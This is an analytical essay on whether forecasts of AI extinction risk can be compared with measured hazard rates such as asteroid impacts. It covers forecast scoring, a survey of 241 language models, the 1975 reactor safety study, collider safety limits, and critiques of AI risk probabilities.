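A forecaster who says "one in a million" could be wrong by a factor of ten without anybody noticing. Suppose the events she calls one-in-a-million really happen 1 time in 100,000. The chance that none of them happens in *n* independent forecasts is then about exp(−n/100,000), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. To rule out an error of this size at the 5% level, she would need to make 100 forecasts a day for more than eight years without a single event happening.

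The opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, takes even longer to find. If her events really happen 1 time in 10 million, the only sign is that too few of them occur. Even a perfect forecaster has a 5% chance of seeing none in 3 million forecasts, so we would need about that many, or 82 years at the same pace, before the lack of events became suspicious.

Forecasts are much easier to test in the range where the XPT's two groups disagreed about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many different events a 0.38% chance. If none of the first 100 happens, the true rate is unlikely to be as high as 3%. But this would test only her general skill with small probabilities, and someone who forecasts coups well might still forecast AI badly.

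Forecasts of even moderately rare events can take decades to check. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries' borders or nuclear status would change. Researchers could not score all of them until 2022.

A faster method is to ask about rare events whose frequency we already know. Karger suggests asking about deaths from bee stings, lightning and falling fridges. In 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. Morris proposes testing forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers set the true probabilities, and checking whether forecasters contradict themselves.

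The scoring rule also has to reward accuracy on small probabilities. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends replacing the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, with a logarithmic score. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gave it 1 in a million. Their Brier penalties are almost identical, at 1.996 and 2.000, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8. A forecast of zero would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

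Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also warn that people tend to ignore tiny probabilities until a question draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight. They suggest dividing an unlikely event into steps, each likely enough to think about. Three steps with a 1% chance each give a one in a million chance overall, if each 1% assumes the earlier steps have happened. But errors multiply too, so if a forecaster says 3% for each step instead of 1%, the result is 27 times too high.

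In comments on Morris' post, Stan Pinsent suggests asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. Grilo suggests asking about a series of death tolls between the XPT's thresholds for catastrophe and extinction. Forecasters thinking about extinction may be picturing the death of 99.9% of people, which would leave about 8 million alive, while the XPT's threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors.

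### Asking 241 language models

Questioning language models is much cheaper than questioning people, and researchers can repeat a question as often as they like, but the way they ask matters here too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers added irrelevant high or low numbers to probability problems. When GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, gave several estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, its answers were 3.27 percentage points higher with the high numbers than with the low ones. On a scale from 0 to 13, the gap was only 0.87 points. The test used just four problems in each condition, none involving tiny probabilities, so it shows only that format can matter.

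Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", using the version with no deadline. On 6 November 2026, Kauk ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, asking for a probability between 0 and 1, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

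| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models agreed with one another far more closely than the researchers did, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. At the default settings, 88% of answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, with a typical model giving about 7% among the cheapest and 13% among the most expensive.

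Kauk concludes that the 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the survey's own published results, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The average would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points if the answers were independent, so that figure probably understates the uncertainty. The agreement among the answers shows what people are likely to hear when they ask a chatbot about the danger, but it is very weak evidence about the danger itself.

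The higher estimates from expensive models are harder to interpret, because more capable models may understand the risk better or may only have learned more thoroughly what people who worry about it write. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes.

Kauk used only one wording, so we don't know whether the estimate would still be 10% if the question asked for odds and included a list of rare events. Nobody has run the four-group experiment on the public, but it would be easy to run on language models, since Kauk collected more than 3,000 answers in a day. If the models' estimates also fell to one in tens of millions, the 10% would seem to result from the format. If they didn't, we still wouldn't know how human experts would respond.

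## What happened when technologies were compared with natural disasters before?

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a study of accidents at nuclear power plants. It estimated that 100 plants had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing an accident that killed at least 1,000 people, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many Americans. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for the summary containing this comparison, although nobody had shown that the estimate was wrong.

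### Nuclear plants and meteors

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, had wanted an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident for years. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) recounts its early attempts to get one. A 1957 report described the damage from a worst-case accident but gave no realistic probability, and some of the experts consulted refused to name one. In the mid-1960s, a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC didn't believe the figures and never published the updated report. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the AEC refused and promised a new study instead.

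That study became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed a team of about 60 people for three years. No American commercial reactor of the type they studied had melted down in about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so the team had no meltdowns to count. But they had data on how often pumps, pipes and valves failed and how often operators made mistakes.

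They used two kinds of diagram to combine these data. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the fuel melts only if both backup pumps then fail. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. The fuel therefore melts in this way once in 10 million reactor-years.

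Rasmussen's team examined thousands of such paths and put the total chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. To estimate the death tolls of the rest, they combined different releases of radioactivity with different weather and numbers of people nearby. Their summary then set the results beside other disasters in the United States:

| Event | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
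|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Plane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Meteor | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a million years |
| 100 nuclear plants | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a million years |

The table mixes observed rates with calculated probabilities. Hurricanes, earthquakes and plane crashes are common enough to count. According to the summary, some of the other events had never been observed, so the team calculated their probabilities with methods like the ones it used for reactors. The matching figures for reactors and meteors were therefore probably both estimates from models.

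The comparison also counted only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one in a million yearly chance per reactor would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. That would be 1,700 cancers in ten years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident was 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 times the chance of the meteor. Some of the patients would survive, but counting cancers could have changed the ranking.

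### What the reviewers found

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were sure that the margin of error, a factor of five in either direction, was far too narrow.

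One reason was that a single cause can disable several safety systems at once. In the example above, suppose one in ten pump failures comes from a maintenance mistake that affects both pumps. Both then fail about 1 time in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000, and a meltdown is 11 times as likely. An earthquake can also disable several systems because it shakes the whole plant, and Lewis and colleagues found mistakes in how the team had calculated the effects of earthquakes. Other errors made reactors seem more dangerous than they were. For example, the team didn't account for workers' ability to improvise in an emergency, as workers had done at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

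Reactors had not run long enough to test the study's estimate. By the time of the review, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. This makes a rate above 1 in 100 per reactor-year unlikely, because at that rate the chance of no meltdowns would be only 5%. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only the models supported the difference. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

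The reviewers didn't object to using judgement, and pointed out that the final odds on racehorses, which are subjective probabilities, agree remarkably well with the results over time. But nobody had seen a meltdown in a commercial reactor, so people estimating its probability lacked the experience that bettors get from seeing many races.

They criticized the summary most harshly, which they thought was written to reassure the public. Critics of a draft had asked the team to label the deaths in its graphs as early deaths and to mark where the curves for other hazards went beyond recorded events, but the team did neither. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a 1979 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with the presenter that the findings might be right but that there was no way to tell.

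The NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the study to compare reactor designs. If they compared reactors with other hazards, though, they had to show the wide uncertainty and warn that estimates far below what experience supports are hard to trust.

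Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down after it lost cooling water through a small leak and the operators misread what was happening. The accident exposed the public to little radiation. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for giving them too little attention. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog post by the commission's staff, credits the accident with rescuing the study. The study's method is now a routine part of nuclear regulation. It had worked well for ranking the dangers inside a reactor, which is much easier than comparing the risk from a reactor with the risk from meteors.

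We can now check the estimate of 1 in 20,000 against a longer record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima in Japan count as one accident or three. That is one accident every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, or 4 to 10 times the estimated rate. The comparison is rough because the worldwide record includes Chernobyl, whose design the American study didn't cover. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, the kind of shared cause that worried the reviewers.

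*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that studies of past accidents almost always give a higher risk than engineering models do. But the consultancy Science Applications, Inc. had argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high. If that applied to meltdowns, the true rate would be 1 in 240,000 reactor-years, and we would expect about one sixteenth of a meltdown in 15,000 reactor-years. However, Science Applications also thought the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

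### The Moon as a safety record

Particle physicists had an advantage over nuclear engineers, because collisions similar to those in their experiments had been occurring in nature for billions of years. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb ordinary nuclei until it consumed the Earth.

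Brookhaven asked a group of physicists to examine the danger. In a revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once. They also offer evidence that doesn't depend entirely on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei such as iron. These have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times with enough energy to match an earlier accelerator, without destroying the Moon.

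If the Moon has survived *N* collisions, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much higher than 1/*N*. An experiment with *n* similar collisions then has at most about an *n*/*N* chance of disaster. RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so its limit was about 2 × 10^−17.

But RHIC's collisions had more energy and involved gold, and nuclei that heavy are roughly 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Also, when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, a strangelet from the collision would fly off at nearly the speed of light and might break up before it stopped. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive.

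In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the paper whose 500-million-year claim Kent criticised, Dar and colleagues therefore consider collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would eventually drift into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. But this argument fails if strangelets last long enough to destroy the Earth but not long enough to reach a star. Kent also examines the assumptions behind the Moon argument in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. If only collisions involving gold at RHIC's energy count, the Moon's survival gives no limit.

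Kent also objected to how the physicists described their limits. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, that limit allows up to 600,000 expected deaths. Even the main limit from Dar and colleagues, 2 in 100 million over ten years, allows up to 120. The leader of a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN called multiplying the probability by the population "absurd", but Kent thought RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

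For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which allow about a one in a million chance per year of killing around five people. Scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, the same standard requires the risk of killing everyone to be below about 10^−15 per year. Valuing future generations would make the standard even stricter.

As Kent stresses, the limit is not an estimate, and the true risk may well be zero. But the Moon could also have survived a risk as high as the limit. If an average of one disaster were expected over its lifetime, it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. A limit that ruled out higher risks with 95% confidence would be about three times as high.

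After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, but still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. According to Kent, the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven apparently never sought approval again. RHIC began its experiments in 2000, and no catastrophe followed. We should expect that outcome even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000, so it doesn't show whose standard was right.

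Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) made the same argument about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They calculated that cosmic rays striking Earth have already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. On its own, Earth's survival only limits the risk from one more programme to about 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. The Sun's survival gives a much stronger limit, because it has been exposed to the equivalent of about a billion programmes.

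Speed was a problem here too, since a microscopic black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the fast ones. Such stars have lasted a very long time, so either the black holes don't form or they do no harm. This made the stars a closer natural comparison to the LHC, rather than just a source of more collisions.

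### The asteroid test

Some of the people who made policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a standard known as the asteroid test. A man-made extinction risk passes if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid or, in a stricter version, much smaller. Kent puts the threshold at about 1 in a billion per year. He starts from a 1 in 100 million yearly chance that an asteroid 10 km wide hits the Earth, then allows for the possibility that humans would survive.

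We can apply this to the limits for RHIC by dividing each one by the number of years it covers.

| Basis for the limit | Limit per year | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues | 2 in a trillion | 500 times lower |
| Exploding stars, main limit of Dar and colleagues | 2 in a billion | 2 times higher |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
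| Moon, a weaker limit mentioned by Dar and colleagues | 1 in 5,000 | 200,000 times higher |
| Moon, counting only collisions with gold at RHIC's energy | No limit | Can't be compared |

RHIC can be shown to have been safer than an asteroid only with the most favourable assumptions. The limits based on other assumptions leave open whether it was safer or more dangerous. Each limit also holds only if the argument behind it is correct.

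Passing the test wouldn't make a risk acceptable either. A collider's risk adds to the asteroid risk rather than replacing it. A one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing everyone still means six expected deaths a year in a population of six billion. Kent compares this use of the test to the defence of an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without their consent and says that far more die of natural causes. Nobody would accept that defence, because people can stop the industry, unlike old age.

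Whether we should accept an avoidable risk depends on what we gain by taking it, what avoiding it would require, and whether the people in danger have any say, none of which we can learn from how often asteroids hit the Earth. The threshold also applies to one project at a time. If 100 projects each had a risk just below it, together they would be nearly 100 times as dangerous as the asteroid. And asteroid impacts are no longer entirely unavoidable, since astronomers can find asteroids and engineers may be able to deflect them. If we reduced the asteroid risk to almost nothing, projects that used to pass the test would fail it, although they had become no more dangerous.

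Kent acknowledges that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable. Nobody can prove that a new experiment has no risk, so a society that demanded proof would have to give up research that might save lives. A project whose risk is 1% of the asteroid risk also barely changes humanity's chance of survival. If a million dollars would reduce the asteroid risk more than the project's risk, it makes sense to spend the money on asteroids first. This is a good argument for using the test to decide which dangers to examine first, but a weaker one for using it to permit a project, because avoiding the project's risk might require giving up very little.

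LeCun's comparison can be used like the asteroid test, to imply that a risk smaller than an asteroid's needs no special concern. That conclusion would need a separate argument about the benefits of AI and the cost of making it safer. Few forecasters would rate AI's risk that low anyway. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 averages 1 in 20,500 a year, about 49,000 times Kent's threshold.

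### How governments rank mixed hazards

Governments have to compare hazards that have good records with hazards that don't, because they divide one budget among them. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, prepares for both hurricanes and terrorism. In 2010, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the department's methods in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*. The council approved of the department's models of natural disasters, which are based on long records and which researchers had checked against real events. It found none of the department's other methods reliable enough yet to support decisions.

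The department treated risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequences. For a flood, these are roughly how often the water rises, how easily the water gets in and how much damage it does. Multiplying them works reasonably well for floods because how often a river rises doesn't depend on the strength of a town's walls. But terrorists choose weak targets, so the threat depends on the vulnerability. If guards make one airport safer, an attack on another may become more likely, and past attacks are a poor guide to where the next one will be.

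The reviewers concluded that no single number could meaningfully combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters. They recommended against ranking everything on one scale, and thought officials could learn more from describing the risks side by side.

RAND, a research organisation, took a similar approach in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which followed a 2022 act of Congress. It covers asteroids and comets, supereruptions, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. For asteroids and supereruptions, the researchers could use rates from physical records. They treated AI mainly as something that could worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and discussed how the risk might change over the next decade. A government can therefore use the report to see which risks are growing, but not to work out how many times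 more likely an AI catastrophe is than an asteroid impact.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) puts accidents, natural hazards and attacks on one chart. It describes a reasonable worst case for each emergency and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate the likelihood over five years from records, models and expert judgement. For attacks, they estimate it over two years from attackers' aims and abilities and the target's vulnerability. Two risks with the same likelihood score can therefore refer to different periods and rest on very different evidence.

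The scores are also too coarse for the rarest events. The lowest likelihood score, 1, covers everything below 0.2%. A supereruption has a chance of about 1 in 3,400 in five years and an impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid about 1 in 100,000, so both would score 1, although the supereruption is about 30 times as likely. The scores are sensible for planning for floods and power cuts, but they aren't precise enough to resolve disagreements about extinction. The government covers the long-term risks of AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks, which doesn't place them on the chart.

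| Assessment | Hazards with good records | Hazards without them | Single ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 2010 | Tested models based on records | Methods not yet reliable enough for decisions | Advised against it |
| RAND, 2024 | Measured rates and models | Mainly descriptions and expected trends | No |
| UK register, 2025 | Probability over five years | Judged probability, over two years for attacks | One chart with broad scores |

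### Which comparisons people accept

Before the reactor study was finished, Dixy Lee Ray, the head of the AEC, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Bartel notes that critics objected because the odds in poker are known exactly, while the odds of a meltdown were very uncertain. Unlike poker players, people living near a reactor may also have had no choice about taking the risk.

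Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) wrote the best-known advice on comparing risks, a manual for chemical plant managers called *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*. They sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The top rank includes comparing a risk with the same risk at a different time, with a safety standard, or with other estimates of it. The second rank includes comparisons between ways of solving the same problem, or between acting and doing nothing. The lowest rank contains comparisons between unrelated risks, such as a chemical plant and driving or lightning. Managers often used these to suggest that people who accept one risk should accept the other, and listeners resented it.

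Comparing AI with an asteroid, or reactors with meteors, is among the least acceptable comparisons in this ranking. Comparing the superforecasters' 0.38% with the AI experts' 3% is in the top rank because both are estimates of the same risk.

The manual's ranking was based on experience and earlier research on how people perceive risk, but it was untested. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups of people to rate 14 of the manual's own examples. They found no correlation between these ratings and the manual's predictions. The participants were judging statements about an imaginary plant, and people who live near a real plant and distrust the company might react differently. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat the five ranks as established.

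Comparisons can also help people understand a number. Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009), in *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception in High- and Low-Numerate Individuals*, showed 257 people ladders of risks from radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. Some of the ladders also gave the number of cigarettes that would be equally dangerous. People who were bad with numbers had trouble telling low, medium and high levels of radon apart without the cigarette comparison, but did much better with it.

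Radon and smoking both cause lung cancer, and researchers have measured both risks in large numbers of people. Asteroids and AI have much less in common, and most people don't know how likely an asteroid impact is. We therefore can't infer from the radon result whether people would understand a forecast about AI better by comparing it with asteroid risk.

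## Can a measured rate and a judgement be compared at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments can use an estimate of the risk from asteroids but should ignore any estimate of the chance that AI will wipe us out. If they are right, there is little point in dividing one number by the other, however carefully we match the outcomes and dates.

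### No past cases, no theory and no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from publishing their AI models, has to justify this to people who disagree. If the government's justification relies on a probability, that probability needs a basis that a sceptic could accept. They know of only three: similar past events, a reliable theory, or the judgement of a forecaster we have reason to trust.

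An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. No class is a perfect match, but choosing a different one might change the estimate by only 20%. The choice matters more for unusual political events such as Greece leaving the eurozone, which could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from a treaty. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

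A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computing power a human-level machine would need by comparing it with the brain. That guess rests on much less certain assumptions, and it doesn't show whether people could control the machine.

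Without a measured rate, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by AI at least a 12% chance by 2100, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. Most of their reasons were speculation anyone could produce, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might leave us alone and look for resources in space.

Someone who predicts elections well may have no idea about AI, so we can't simply trust the forecaster with the best record, as we normally would. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't even use scores to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100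 million forecasts for F to reliably get a better logarithmic score than G, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

These numbers are far too pessimistic for a test designed to catch G. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events, so chance differences in which events happen can hide F's small advantage. If both forecast the same events, most of that luck cancels out. If we also choose only events with a true probability below 1%, F would have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than G after about 1,100 events. Karger's questions about lightning and bee stings could therefore expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They couldn't show that someone who forecasts lightning deaths well also forecasts AI well, so that part of the objection stands.

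Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high guesses, because a forecaster who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible biases in the other direction because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI has the burden of proof. Assigning the burden that way may be fair in politics, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

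*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, restates the argument. It calls the danger from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could tell us whether it is. The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense, since it was always either going to hit the Earth or miss. Nuclear war isn't, because no amount of measurement today would settle whether it will happen. The paper recommends that governments choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions are wrong, instead of weighing costs against probabilities. Examples include early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

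The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows that a speculative risk can have a useful probability. Astronomers estimated a 3.1% chance that it would hit Earth, which was a good reason to keep watching it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe lack measurements like those behind the asteroid estimate, so there is reason to trust them less and to look for better evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* still warns against "the false comfort of prediction". But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close it is to doing AI research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and his colleagues give no probability of disaster and still want society's resilience to be the main defence. But anyone who has a probability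 should change it if later agents start to pass such tests.

### Doing without a number

A reader commenting below the 2024 essay points out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they know which policies increase it. They also recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks whether those policies should also be good ones if the risk is high.

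A word like "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one than a number, as Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000 if that attack happened.

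Hickman doesn't notice that these numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction afterwards gives 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. But the mistake supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "more concerned".

She also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article called "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". One success proves little, and the forecasters had fresh news to react to every day, which is less true of extinction by AI. But the invasion had no obvious reference class either, and the forecasts were still more useful than the article's headline.

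Governments can't avoid deciding whether to regulate AI companies by refusing to estimate the risk, since leaving the companies alone is a decision too. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that we often have to use rough, disputed probabilities from experts because there is nothing better. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

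Price's title is a rule for deciding which warnings to take seriously. The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He therefore puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger from AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. That rate is a tenth of Ord's estimate of the risk of extinction by asteroid in the next hundred years.

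Price's rule, like the asteroid test for colliders, works better for deciding which dangers to investigate than which technologies to permit. Both burdens of proof can then be right, since studying a risk should require much less evidence than banning a technology.

### How much judgement is in a measured rate?

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources on human extinction and other global catastrophes. About 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on opinion. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between AI and asteroids.

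But estimates that start from data can disagree even more than opinions do. Two groups estimated the risk that research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, yet their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. By comparison, 10% and one in a million differ by five.

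Beard and colleagues also gave each method informal ratings for rigour and for how well it handles uncertainty, among other things:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events with a simple model | Low | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium |
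| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High |

Some asteroid estimates belong in the last row because astronomers have detailed models of objects near the Earth. An estimate from a short list of past disasters belongs in the first row, which ranks lower than a survey. These ratings are opinions, but they suggest that dividing numbers into measured and judged is too crude a way to decide which to trust.

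Beard and colleagues recommend more structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. Seth Baum replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that researchers must trade a method's rigour against its ease of use. Beard and colleagues accepted this but argued that the field could easily improve on both. For example, many estimates come without reasons or a statement of uncertainty, and adding these takes little work.

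### When the argument might be wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the right probability only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

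Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose we also think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

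The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. In another study, about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Most of these errors wouldn't change a paper's conclusion. However, a result can be wrong even when the calculation is correct, because the model is bad or the theory behind it is false.

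Ord's estimate for asteroids could be flawed too, but this matters less because other evidence limits how high the risk could be, and there is no similar limit for AI. Suppose the estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong. If it is, we could use the long-run rate for asteroids at least 5 km wide, about 1 in 60,000 per century, and assume that every impact kills everyone. Allowing for this possibility raises Ord's one in a million by less than 2%. If we instead used only the evidence from our species' survival, and attributed all the natural risk it allows to asteroids, the estimate would roughly double.

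### Could anyone be sure enough that AI is safer than an asteroid?

In October 2026, LeCun said he had no concerns at all about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). That isn't quite a probability, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes his probability as "effectively zero".

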